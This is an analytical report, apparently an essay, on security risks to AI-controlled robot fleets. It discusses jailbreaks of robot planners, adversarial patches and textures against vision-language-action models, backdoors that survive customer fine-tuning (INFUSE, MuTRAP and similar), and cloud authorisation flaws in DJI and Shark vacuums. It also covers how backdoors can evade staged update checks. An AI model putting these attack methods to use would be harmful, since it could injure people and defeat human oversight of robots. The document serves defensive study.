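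The group is not entirely independent of the security business. Its own description on CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* page names the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory as the organisers of its "hacking village". VicOne also helped to build the database. VicOne's *As robots move into critical missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", although VicOne sells protection against flaws of this kind. The database is open, so outsiders can check the counts, but the safety ratings depend more on the group's judgement.

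A more serious problem, which would remain even if the group had no commercial ties, is that publicly disclosed flaws are a biased sample of the flaws that exist. A flaw enters a database only after somebody has obtained the robot, found the flaw and published it, and each step favours some robots and some flaws over others. The security researcher Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE RAS that his colleagues concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. An expensive robot behind a factory fence could have just as many flaws without any of them being recorded.

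People also have to report what they find. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum about an earlier project, one participant said the US national database had few robot entries because people had not submitted any. His group had contributed three that year, all for the widely used Robot Operating System.

An invented example shows how far this could distort the percentages. Suppose robots have 1,000 flaws that attackers can exploit remotely and 1,000 that require touching the machine. Remote flaws impress other researchers and earn larger rewards, so researchers publish 40 percent of them but only 10 percent of the others. The database will then contain 400 remote flaws and 100 others. Remote flaws will make up 80 percent of its records, close to the group's real figure, although they are only half of all the flaws.

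If researchers have published 167 ways to attack robots over a network without logging in, those flaws are real despite the bias in the sample. But the counts cannot show whether ordinary flaws are more common or more dangerous than jailbreaks. Databases like this one were developed to record faults in particular versions of software, and a model's tendency to comply with bad requests fits that format poorly, so a low number of recorded jailbreaks would be weak evidence that jailbreaks are rare.

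### Failures that fit neither explanation

Ma and colleagues argue that many robot failures cannot be explained by weaknesses in language models alone or by the classical flaws of computer-controlled machines alone. They write "many", not "most", and do not count how many failures fall outside the two categories. By classical flaws they mean attacks on sensors, controls, motors and timing, so a missing cloud password does not fit neatly into either category. Four of them also worked on the Go2 study, so the two papers are not independent support for the same conclusion.

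In their view, a significant class of failures comes from mismatches between a robot's decisions and the physical world. A plan can make sense in words and still be dangerous, as when a robot arm told to "move quickly" uses too much force. Small errors in perception can grow as the robot acts on them, observes the result and acts again. Robots also often continue when they are uncertain instead of slowing down to look again. Steps that are individually safe can combine into something unsafe. For example, a robot might move six boxes without touching anybody but leave them in front of a fire door.

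If this is right, a maker could secure every account, train its model to refuse every malicious request, and still sell a robot that injures people. So it would be a mistake to conclude from the ordinary-security objection that securing the network is enough.

The thesis also complicates the forecast of a mass compromise, because an action's harm depends on the robot's surroundings. One malicious instruction sent to 10,000 robots would do little in an empty warehouse but might break somebody's arm in a crowded corridor. The harm would therefore be uneven even though the robots were compromised together. This is limited comfort, because even if only one robot in a hundred hurt someone, 100 people would be injured.

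Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 500 papers in *Safety in Embodied AI*. They point out that Ma and colleagues do not sort attacks and defences by the part of the robot they concern, which makes it hard to test how many failures would remain if the model and the controls were both sound. Li and colleagues also identify the instability of robots' planning under jailbreak attacks as an overlooked problem, so jailbreaks remain relevant in the broader view of robot safety.

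### How jailbreaks and ordinary flaws can combine

The early-warning side's best answer to the ordinary-security objection is that the two kinds of weakness often occur in the same robot and can make each other worse. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, cites RoboPAIR's perfect score on the Go2 as a sign that "cyber" and "behavioral" barriers may fail at the same time once a language model influences the robot. RoboPAIR tested only the behavioural barrier, but Huang and colleagues found nine ordinary security flaws in the same product, so the Go2 seems to have had both kinds of weakness.

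A jailbreak can even give an attacker access to a robot's ordinary software. Qu and colleagues gained full administrator rights on a Unitree robot through its language model. Someone who thinks ordinary security matters most could reply that the real fault was letting the model run code with those rights, which is an old kind of mistake with a known remedy. That seems correct, but it also means that the maker's security staff would have to plan for a jailbroken model.

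The model's refusals can also matter after a break-in. Suppose a thief steals an operator's account that can send plain-language requests to 500 cleaning robots but can't control their motors directly. If the model reliably refuses harmful requests, the theft may cause only confusion. If an ordinary rewording gets past the model, as happened in most of the RoboPAIR trials, the thief can misuse all 500 robots. A thief with full administrator rights could bypass the model altogether, as the agent that took over the mowers could have done. How much jailbreaks matter to a fleet therefore depends largely on how much control a stolen account provides.

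Another argument is that jailbreaks will account for more of the remaining danger as makers fix the ordinary flaws. Engineers have long known how to require a login or check that an update is genuine, but nobody has a complete cure for jailbreaks. The argument is plausible for a careful maker, but applying it to the whole industry assumes progress that IOActive did not find between 2017 and 2026.

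The two sides disagree less about remedies than about what the laboratory results mean. Although Recorded Future is alarmed about AI-controlled robots, it mostly recommends ordinary precautions: stricter purchasing rules, tighter network controls, continuous monitoring and a plan for working without the robots if the owner has to take a fleet offline. Barez wants safety layers that do not rely on the AI model, and these can help against both sorts of attack. For example, a speed cap inside the motor controller would restrain both a jailbroken planner and an intruder with the owner's password, provided neither could switch it off.

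## Whether one attack works on every robot that shares a model

The forecast of a mass jailbreak assumes that an attack that works on one robot will also work on others that share its model. This is nearly true by definition for exact copies. If two humanoids run the same weights, standing instructions and software, a request or picture that misleads one should usually mislead the other in a similar scene. The assumption is less certain for robots whose owners have trained the model further, and for robots whose makers built different bodies around the same base model.

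In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues write that modern image encoders serve as shared foundations whose vulnerabilities pass to every system built on them. This is a reason to expect an attack on one robot to work on others with the same encoder. But those robots may differ in everything that comes after the encoder, so an attack could mislead the encoder without changing what the robot does.

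### What stays the same after further training

In a VLA, an image encoder turns a picture into features, which are numbers that describe the scene. A small component called a projector converts the features into a form that the language model accepts. The language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into movements.

Further training changes some of these parts much more than others. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training on new tasks. The encoder, projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the part that reads the robot's joint positions. If a customer trains a model to fold towels, the way it moves may therefore change while the way it processes images stays almost the same. A picture that disrupts the base model's encoder would then probably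 disrupt the customer's version too.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose an image has features z in a model that the attacker can study and features g in the target. Suppose also that g = zA + e, where A is a fixed matrix and e is whatever A leaves unexplained. If an attack changes z by Δz, the change in the target satisfies

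‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which A can scale a change, and ε is the most that the unexplained part can differ between the normal and the altered image. For example, with σ = 0.5 and ε = 2, a change of 10 units in the first model guarantees a change of at least 3 in the target. If σ is only 0.1, the target might not change at all.

When Lu and colleagues compared two models' features, a relation of this kind accounted for about 65 percent of the variation, and the most strongly shared directions matched almost perfectly. This is a good reason to expect some transfer, but it does not establish the guarantee, because σ depends on the direction that A preserves worst. A large change in the features is also a poor guide to what the robot will do next.

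An attack that works on the encoder could still fail because of other differences between robots. Some VLAs produce one movement at a time from a fixed vocabulary, while others produce a continuous stretch of motion. One robot may have a single camera, while another has a second camera on its wrist that still has a clear view when the first doesn't. For planners, the obstacle is often the list of functions, since a request may produce code that is valid for a wheeled robot but calls functions that a humanoid doesn't have.

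### A printed patch and a patterned bowl

Lu and colleagues tested transfer with a patch of coloured noise that covered about 5 percent of the camera image. They had full access to OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and searched for a pattern that pushed the model's features far from normal and drew its attention away from the relevant objects. They then tried the same patch on models they had not used in the search. The tests ran in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household tasks such as moving bowls. Each model attempted each of 40 tasks ten times.

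In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead had the attacker repaint only one plate or bowl. They built textures for OpenVLA and for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and each texture had to work across ten LIBERO tasks. On the models they were built for, the textures cut average success from 90.0 to 48.4 percent. The researchers then tried each texture on the other model.

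| Attack | Built on | Tested on | Success without attack | Success with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Lu and colleagues) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one version trained on all the tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| Patch (Lu and colleagues) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, four versions trained on ten tasks each | 97% | 43.5% |
| Patch (Lu and colleagues) | OpenVLA | π0 | 92% | 86% |
| Textures (Dai and colleagues) | π0.5 | OpenVLA | 82% | 46% |
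| Textures (Dai and colleagues) | OpenVLA | π0.5 | 98% | 94.5% |

The last two rows are averages over both objects and two groups of tasks.

OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with further training and a different way of producing movements, much like a customer's version of a base model. The patch nearly disabled one version and badly damaged the other four, although the researchers had no access to any of them. Among those four, success fell to 3 percent on the version for long tasks and to between 43 and 66 percent on the others. The difference may be because the researchers built the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained for the long tasks, although a long task also gives a robot more chances to fail.

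The patch lowered success by only six points on π0, which differs from OpenVLA in its language model, training data and action head. Part of that drop could come from having any distracting picture in view rather than from the attack transferring, because Lu and colleagues found that a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success by about five points. Older patches by other researchers left π0's success rate at between 88.5 and 92 percent, so the new one was slightly more harmful.

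A texture built for π0.5 seriously disrupted OpenVLA, but a texture built for OpenVLA hardly affected π0.5. If the two models had the same weakness, the attack should have transferred in both directions. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA's poor tolerance of unfamiliar surfaces, and their control tests support this. Covering the plate or bowl in random noise instead of an attack texture lowered OpenVLA's average success from 82 to 65.5 percent but barely affected π0.5. Nearly half of OpenVLA's loss in the fourth row of the table could therefore come from the unusual surface alone.

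When an attack is reported to transfer to a second model, the two models may share a flaw, or the second may be so fragile that almost any disturbance makes it fail. A maker could fix that fragility by training a more robust model, while still using the same base model as its competitors.

Distance would also weaken the patch in a real room. Lu and colleagues built a patch from recordings of real robots and tested it at different sizes on the four OpenVLA-OFT versions. The models' task success rate was about 80 percent when the patch covered 3 percent of the image, 61.5 percent at the usual patch size and 21 percent when it covered 10 percent. A sign covers only a quarter as much of the image when a robot is twice as far away, so the effect of one poster in a warehouse would vary greatly with each robot's distance from it.

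Lu and colleagues also tried the patch on a physical robot, which attempted three tasks three times each and failed every time. They do not name the model that controlled it, so these trials add little evidence about which models share the weakness. Dai and colleagues worked only in simulation.

### Common weaknesses without a common model

Some failures appear in many models whether or not they share weights. *EnvTrap* (2026) describes an attacker who only arranges the surroundings so that a normally harmless sequence of movements has a bad result. The models completed 85.9 percent of tasks in safe scenes and set off the trap in 83.6 percent of dangerous ones. In both cases they identified the right object and made nearly the same movements, without accounting for the side effects.

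The pattern held across VLAs and models built around predicting how the world will change. It also resembles the failure on ordinary second requests in the RoboPAIR experiments, in which the planner failed to predict the consequences of harmless-sounding steps. Buying robots from several makers would give little protection against this kind of weakness. However, each trap depends on a particular arrangement of objects, which someone has to set up at each robot's location.

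An attack can also fail on the same robot when the task changes. *ANNIE* (2025) reports an attack that succeeded more than half of the time, in simulation and on real robots, but had trouble with tasks outside its training data. An attacker using one method against a mixed fleet needs it to work on different tasks as well as different models, and a fleet of household robots may be doing hundreds of different jobs at any moment.

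### Making a robot fail and making it do a chosen act

Lu and colleagues count the attack as successful when the robot fails its task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, but that failure does not necessarily hurt anyone. The patch is also not a robot jailbreak in the strict sense, since dropping a bowl isn't the kind of act that a model's safeguards should refuse. An attack like this could still be serious for a fleet in a hospital or a factory if it stopped thousands of robots from working, even if they all stopped safely. But a forecast that attackers could make robots injure people needs evidence that they can control the robots as well as disrupt them.

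Dai and colleagues measured the robot's movements and its task success separately. They designed most of their textures to push the robot's hand upward, and compared each movement with the one the same model would have made without the texture. On one group of tasks, the textures shifted π0.5's movements upward in 61 to 65.5 percent of steps, compared with about 43 percent for random noise, and task success fell to 33 and 40 percent. On the other group, the hand also drifted upward, but the robot still finished about three-quarters of its tasks.

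OpenVLA behaved differently. The most damaging texture cut its success rate to 25 percent but moved the hand slightly downward on average, not upward as the attackers intended, so they made the robot fail without controlling how. Textures made for one model and used on the other shifted the hand upward only slightly, whichever model they were made for. On OpenVLA, the transferred textures mainly disrupted the robot rather than steering its hand.

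An attacker who can reliably push a robot's movements upward is still far from making it carry out a chosen action. To pick up a knife and use it, a robot must approach the knife, grasp it, carry it and aim it, correcting its movements along the way. A texture that adds the same bias to every step is more likely to spoil such a sequence than to produce one. An attacker would have a better chance by training the sequence into the model beforehand, which is one reason to take backdoors seriously.

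### Backdoors that survive a customer's training

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a base model instead of looking for a flaw shared by the models built from it. Gong and colleagues note that a backdoor in the model's weights can affect other components of the robots that use it. Researchers have already moved from simulations to real machines; Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), for example, developed TrojanRobot, a backdoor for robot arms that use a vision-language model to interpret the scene. For a fleet, the main question is whether the backdoor remains after each customer trains the model on its own data.

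Earlier backdoors mostly faded when someone trained the model further on clean data, as a customer would. BadVLA, one of the most advanced, uses ordinary three-dimensional objects as triggers. When Zhou and colleagues tested it after this training, it succeeded only 31.7 percent of the time on OpenVLA and 45.2 percent on π0.5. They were promoting a rival method, but the result makes sense because BadVLA assumes an attacker who can also influence the customer's training.

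Zhou and colleagues' own method, INFUSE, uses the uneven changes described above. They identified the parts of the model that further training hardly alters, then trained only those parts on poisoned demonstrations in which an object such as a blue mug served as the trigger. After training on clean data, the backdoor still worked 95.3 percent of the time on OpenVLA and 85.9 percent on π0.5. When they planted it in the parts that change most, it worked 10.8 percent of the time, which is strong evidence that the choice of parts made the difference. *ATAAT* (2026) proposes a similar explanation at a smaller scale: a backdoor can sit in parameters that the new task does not use, which training therefore changes little.

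Zhou and colleagues also tested a real robot arm and report an attack success rate of 79.8 percent. This rate compares how often the robot completes its task with and without the trigger, so it measures task failure, not whether the robot performed an action the attacker chose. The backdoor clearly worked, but the arm failed most of the time even without the trigger. It completed about 28 percent of tasks when the mug was absent and about 5 percent when it was present.

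They describe the backdoor as effective after "arbitrary" further training, but the tests don't support a claim that broad. In the main experiments, the attacker and the customer both used tasks from the LIBERO simulator. A maker that moves a model to a humanoid with new cameras and hands may need to retrain the encoder much more heavily, and that could remove more of the backdoor.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that is closer to the harmful case. The trigger makes the robot complete a different task, such as picking up a cup and placing it when the instruction was to move a bowl. The attack poisoned only 1 percent of the training demonstrations. Averaged over four VLAs and four groups of tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task 78.2 percent of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT on one group, the rate was 86.4 percent. Without the trigger,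 the same model still completed 95.2 percent of its ordinary tasks, so a customer would have little reason to suspect a backdoor in normal use.

This attack is harder than the 1 percent figure suggests. The attacker must run the training as well as supply the poisoned demonstrations, because the method trains separate sets of parameters on clean and poisoned data and then merges them. A dishonest supplier could do this, as could an intruder who controlled the supplier's training system, but not a stranger who only added a few bad recordings to a public dataset. The researchers also optimised the attack for each model, so their results on four VLAs show that the method works on different models, but not that one backdoor spreads among unrelated models.

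Someone still has to put the trigger in front of each robot, unless it is already there. A rare object keeps the backdoor hidden, but the attacker has to get it to every target. A common object, such as a blue mug, might set off robots in thousands of kitchens with no further effort, but at random times and probably starting with the first customer who owned one. The maker would then have a good chance of finding the fault before many robots were in use. A backdoor triggered by a date, or by a word sent through a cloud service, would avoid this problem.

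Cleaning the camera images did not help much against INFUSE. The attack still worked more than 87 percent of the time after heavy image compression, and more than 90 percent of the time after the researchers added noise or reset a fifth of the model's modules. A defence in *When Attention Betrays* (2026) looks more promising. Without any retraining, it searches for parts of the image that draw abnormal attention from the model, then reconstructs the image without them before the robot acts. Zhou and colleagues found that their backdoored models still concentrated on the trigger after further training, which is the kind of sign this defence looks for.

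### When the shared model is clean

Robots that share a large model can also share a backdoor, even if nobody has tampered with the model itself. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University, 2025) demonstrates this for planners. It considers robots that send their requests to one language model on a central server. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers that steers the model towards a particular kind of work, such as kitchen tasks. The soft prompt is small enough to train cheaply, and many companies might leave that job to a specialist.

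In the MuTRAP attack, the attacker supplies the training data for the soft prompt or has access to its training, but cannot alter the robot or the model on the server. With the poisoned soft prompt, the model produces normal plans until an instruction contains a chosen word. It then produces a harmful plan that the robot can carry out.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. When a trigger word was present, the models produced the complete harmful sequence in 97.3 to 100 percent of plans. Without one, they gave the correct, harmless response at least 99.4 percent of the time. The attack can also use many triggers at once, which makes the pattern harder for a defender to find. With 20 triggers, even the least effective worked 98.1 percent of the time, and unrelated words set off the harmful plan in only 1.6 percent of cases. When the researchers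 chose the triggers by hand, as in earlier backdoors, unrelated words set it off in 40.3 percent of cases, which an owner would soon have noticed.

These percentages count plans, not injuries. The team did carry out a plan on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base. It made a cutting motion with a toy knife on a model hand instead of cutting a toy apple. This is the clearest example here of a robot performing a harmful act chosen by an attacker, and it required both prior access to the training and a trigger in the instruction.

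MuTRAP's backdoor is in a soft prompt, so robots that share a model may not all have it. A warehouse robot could use the same server as the kitchen robots and be unaffected because it loads a different soft prompt. Every kitchen robot that loads the poisoned prompt would have the backdoor. The small files that adapt a model may therefore be a better guide than the model's name to which robots could fail together.

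Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, thinks the attack is practical because many robotics companies do not train their own language models. He says in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) that they may use one trained by a third party with more computing power or knowledge of a particular industry. He says the attacker would need to know the application and the model's architecture. A supplier that trained the model for the company would know both.

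The same group developed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model to judge a plan before the robot acts on it. The judge assesses each step in light of how earlier steps have changed the surroundings. In an example from Patel, a robot puts someone's medication in a cardboard box and is later told to throw the box away. Neither step is alarming by itself, but the judge should detect that the second would destroy the medication.

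PROTEA examines the plan rather than what caused it, so it could in principle stop a jailbreak as well as a backdoor. The team tested several language models as judges on harmless plans and on malicious ones hidden with varying care. Shiqi Zhang, another of the researchers, calls the defence "reasonably accurate", but Patel notes that the university's announcement gave no detection rate, so it is hard to know how well it would protect a fleet. If the judge missed 5 percent of harmful plans at random, a trigger sent to 10,000 robots would still work on about 500, but if it missed the same plan every time, all 10,000 would carry it out. A judge shared by every robot is also another common component that an attacker would have good reason to study.

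The method also needs a plan to read. A planner provides one, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns images directly into movements may not, in which case its owner would need a different check.

### Different bodies and different makers

Robots that share a model may have very different bodies, and the experiments above do not test very directly whether an attack that works on one body also works on another. The patch and texture studies changed the target model but kept the same simulated arm, so they are better evidence about differences between models than between bodies.

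The second version of Lu and colleagues' patch is a partial exception. They built it from recordings of a different, real arm, and it still cut the simulator success rate of the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on all the tasks from 98.25 to 40.25 percent. An attack on what a model sees can apparently work on a different arm, at least when the models are closely related. Assuming the same of an attack that dictates a movement would be riskier, because the numbers that raise one robot's hand could do nothing on a robot with different joints, or make it fall over. A robot's physical abilities also limit attacks on planners. A request to block a doorway could work on any robot that moves, but a robot dog with no arm can't pick up a knife, whatever its planner outputs.

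The effect of a shared model seems to depend on what the attacker wants. Attacks that make related robots fail transfer most easily. It is much harder to make all the robots perform one chosen act, unless they also have similar bodies or the attacker has planted the behaviour in advance. That kind of attack is therefore a more plausible threat to a fleet of identical humanoids from one maker than to the whole industry.

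It is hard to tell from product names how widely the industry shares models. Figure develops its own Helix models, but it wrote in 2025 that the larger of Helix's two parts began as an open-weight vision-language model, which it did not name. Another maker may have started from the same model. Google's technical report on Gemini Robotics describes adapting its VLA to robot arms and to Apollo, a humanoid from Apptronik. Nvidia has released GR00T, an open foundation model for humanoids, so any maker can download the weights and train them further.

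None of this shows how many robots run each model. A model demonstrated on one company's robot may not run on the robots that company sells. A maker's total also doesn't show how many of its machines are still alike after customers have retrained them. A hospital that wants to keep its robots from all failing together needs to ask each supplier which base model and image encoder its robots use, who trained them, and which smaller files the robots load for their work.

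## Whether the maker's cloud and updates expose or protect a fleet

The service that runs a fleet is authorized to command every robot in it, so an attacker who gets into the service can command them too.

A weakness that robots share is slower to exploit across a fleet than a channel that connects them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone who joined the internal Wi-Fi network of a Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use, could open its control page without a login, watch through its cameras and steer it. Other Vision 60s with the same version of the controller software have the same fault, but an attacker must get onto each robot's own network. Reaching 100 of them therefore takes roughly 100 times as much work as reaching one, while an attacker using a shared channel can reach the hundredth robot with almost no extra work.

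Many connected robots communicate with their maker through a message broker, a server that passes each message to the devices and apps that have asked for it. Every robot has its own addresses on the broker, called topics, where it reports its position or listens for commands. The broker should check who is connecting (authentication) and which topics that person or machine may use (authorisation). In two large cases from 2026, the makers, DJI and SharkNinja, had working authentication but faulty authorisation.

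### One owner's credential and 7,000 vacuums

Early in 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) describes how he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to reverse-engineer how DJI's phone app communicated with the company's servers. He extracted the token that identified him as his robot's owner and built his own app. When it connected, about 7,000 Romos in 24 countries responded. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI's message broker didn't restrict access to individual topics, so anyone with one valid token could read every device's messages.

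A reporter from The Verge watched Azdoufal demonstrate this on 10 February. Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, which reprints the reporter's story, says that Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages. Every three seconds, the robots reported which rooms they were cleaning and what obstacles they had met. Using only the serial number of a Romo owned by the reporter's colleague, Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room and had 80 percent of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total was more than 10,000 devices.

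The evidence that Azdoufal could control the robots is weaker. He said he could steer them and use their cameras and microphones, and that he had tried this with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had restricted that access, and he could not move the colleague's robot or see through its camera. He could, however, open the video feed of his own Romo without its PIN. TechSpot reports that he could bypass the PIN on any device, which goes further than the reporter's account. DJI conceded only a "theoretical potential" for strangers to watch live video, and said nearly all the activity it had found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "a handful of potential exceptions".

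DJI says that it discovered the flaw itself in late January and released a first patch on 8 February. That patch had not yet reached all of its servers when a spokesperson told The Verge, about half an hour before the demonstration, that the company had resolved the problem the week before. DJI completed a second update on 10 February, and by the next morning Azdoufal's program could not reach any robot, even his own.

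DJI also pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection between robot and server. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers on the connection, but Azdoufal was reading messages at the server as an accepted customer. Certification may not have helped either. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* lists three security certifications for the Romo. If the robot already had them in February, the assessors had not found that one customer could reach another's vacuum.

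### One certificate and the Shark vacuums

SharkNinja's case provides better evidence of control, though on only two machines. A researcher who goes by tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum and extracted the digital certificate that identified it to Amazon's cloud service. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the intended design to private inboxes, one for each vacuum. But the rules let someone with one vacuum's certificate send commands to the inboxes of others in the same Amazon region, a cluster of data centres isolated from those elsewhere.

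CyberInsider reports that tokay0 used the first vacuum's certificate to run commands on a second Shark model and then control its movement. The researcher owned both machines. On models with the right hardware, an intruder could also watch live video, copy the map of the home and read the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored without encryption.

To estimate how many others might be at risk, tokay0 watched the traffic in one region for 24 hours. The traffic included 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 devices, about 44 percent, sent a reply associated with the command feature. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) stresses that the researcher observed these devices but did not test them individually. A reply suggests that a vacuum has the feature, but some of those vacuums might have rejected a stranger's command. The count could also be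 too low, since it covers only one day in one region.

The researcher also found it hard to tell which vacuums had the faulty certificates. An older firmware version on another model had stricter permissions, so SharkNinja may have introduced the mistake when it changed how it set up new machines. The number of vacuums with faulty certificates doesn't by itself limit the size of a possible attack, because the excessive permission belongs to the sender's certificate. An attacker would need only one faulty certificate, and the targets would only need to accept commands from the cloud.

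Amazon's regions limited the damage because the Shark certificate gave no access to vacuums in other regions. Azdoufal, by contrast, could reach DJI's servers for the United States, China and the EU while working from Barcelona. Dividing a fleet into compartments helps even when somebody sets the permissions wrong, although a compartment of 1.5 million devices is still very large.

The attack combined several faults that different teams might have judged minor. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State lists weak protection inside the vacuum, overly broad cloud permissions, and a feature that ran commands sent from the cloud. An engineer who examined only the vacuum could reasonably have concluded that an attacker needed to take it apart and that the danger was limited to that one machine.

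### Other ways in through a maker's service

In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1, an older robot dog, came with a remote-access service that started automatically whenever the robot was online. Anyone with the service's management key could list the connected dogs and open a connection to them. The researchers found records of about 1,900 dogs. Unitree said hackers had obtained the key illegally, and it shut the service down.

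The lawnmowers IOActive tested all shared one login. This is worse than SharkNinja's mistake because a maker cannot cancel a shared login without cutting off the entire fleet. Like DJI, the service that gave a Unitree robot's secret key to any logged-in customer did not check whether the customer owned the robot.

LeRobot, an open-source robotics toolkit from the AI company Hugging Face, had a flaw in its server software. A robot with little computing power can send its camera images to a LeRobot server, which runs the model and returns movement commands. The server accepted data without a login and handled it unsafely, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run their own code there. An intruder could then send false commands to every robot using that server, however well the model resisted jailbreaks. The number of robots at risk depends on how many each user connects to one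 server, which may be only one or two in a laboratory.

Among these cases, only the Ecovacs hijackings of 2024 are known to have involved strangers harassing owners. The attackers shouted slurs through the vacuums' speakers and chased pets in several US cities. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had also used on other websites. Malwarebytes notes that the PIN meant to protect the camera did not help, because the phone app checked it but the server and the vacuum did not. All the vacuums shared this weakness, but the attackers still needed a working password for each household, which probably helps explain why the reports describe a few homes instead of thousands.

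Nobody needed to jailbreak a language model in any of these cases. Azdoufal, who does not work in security, used one only to write his app. The forecast of a mass compromise depends on an attacker being able to reach many robots at once, and the vacuums and mowers meet that condition.

### How an update reaches a robot

A broker usually carries commands that the robot's software already understands. An update can replace that software, including its limits on commands, so an intruder in the update system could do more than an intruder with a stolen customer token. A careful maker releases an update in five steps.

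1. **Build.** Engineers combine the program code, settings and any new model weights into a file. Automated systems usually do the assembly, and testers try the result on a few robots.
2. **Sign.** The maker computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. This produces a signature that nobody can make without the key.
3. **Release in stages.** The update service offers the file to perhaps 1 percent of the fleet, then 10 percent, and then everyone, with a pause after each stage to look for problems.
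4. **Check on the robot.** The robot computes the hash again and uses the maker's public key to verify the signature. It should also check that the file is for its model and is newer than the software it has.
5. **Roll back if necessary.** The robot keeps its previous software in a separate part of its memory and returns to it if the new version fails to start or does not work properly.

An attacker who takes a robot apart learns only the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. That is a large improvement on the Shark vacuum, whose certificate could also be used to command other people's machines.

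Some makers' robots don't check that an update is genuine. The window cleaner that IOActive tested accepted any firmware without verifying a signature and received updates over an unencrypted connection. The exoskeleton's firmware had only a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage to a file but that anyone can recompute after changing the file. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that an attacker could send malicious updates to several Ecovacs models, whose vacuums and base stations communicate over an insecure Wi-Fi link. Robots usually share the weakness of a missing update check, but an attacker who has to use that link must be near each home. The weakness becomes far more dangerous if an intruder also controls the server from which all the robots download updates.

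### What a thief of signing keys gains

In the simplest system, one private key signs every update. A thief with a copy of the key can sign malicious software that every robot will accept as genuine. The thief still has to deliver it, either by intercepting each robot's connection or by breaking into the update service. A thief with both the key and control of the service could replace the whole fleet's software in one action.

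Companies sometimes lose control of important keys. According to DroneXL, Finisterre found private keys for DJI's Amazon cloud in 2017 in code that DJI's developers had published. Those keys exposed flight logs and passport scans. They did not sign updates, but a developer could carelessly publish a signing key in the same way.

Academic researchers and developers of the Tor privacy network described The Update Framework (TUF) in 2010. It assumes that thieves will eventually get some of the signing keys. It divides signing among four roles so that no key kept on a server can approve new software.

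| Role | What it signs | Where the maker should keep the key | What a thief could do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust | Offline, with several people each holding one | Replace all the other keys, after stealing enough of the root keys |
| Targets | The list of approved files and their hashes | Preferably offline | Approve a malicious file, which devices will ignore until the snapshot and timestamp also match |
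| Snapshot | A record of which lists are current | Often on a server | Nothing useful without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of what the latest snapshot is | On a server | Hide new updates for a limited time |

An intruder who takes over the server will often get both the snapshot and timestamp keys. With these keys, the intruder can withhold a security fix but can't install malicious software.

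TUF also lets a maker require several signatures for one role. If one key is enough to approve an update and each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the yearly risk of a thief being able to approve one is 5 percent. If approval needs two keys out of three and the thefts are independent, the risk falls to about 0.7 percent. The improvement disappears if an engineer keeps all three keys on the same laptop, because a single theft then takes them all.

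Uptane, a version of TUF that researchers designed for cars, adds a second service called the director. The image repository lists the approved software and keeps its main signing keys offline. The director, which must be online, selects the files for each car and signs that selection. The car installs a file only if it matches the signed records from both services. An attacker who controls the director could still assign a bad combination of approved files, but could not introduce a new malicious one. Robots could use the same arrangement, since their makers also need to send different software to different machines.

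None of this helps if malicious code enters the file before an honest employee signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's build system, and SolarWinds signed the resulting software and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers. A robot maker has to protect the build as well, for example by building the file on two separate systems and comparing the hashes.

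Staged release can catch malicious updates that signature checks miss, but an attacker may get around it in two ways. An attacker who controls the release service may be able to send the update to every robot at once, unless the maker requires a separate approval for each stage and the robots check for it. An attacker can also use software that behaves normally until a chosen date, which will pass a week of observation on 1 percent of the robots. A backdoored model would pass too if its trigger didn't come up during that week.

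### A faulty update with no attacker

A maker can disable its own fleet through the same channel. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows on many companies' computers, did something similar on 19 July 2024. It sent out a small data file describing suspicious activity for the software to look for. The software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automated checker should have rejected the file, but the checker also had a fault.

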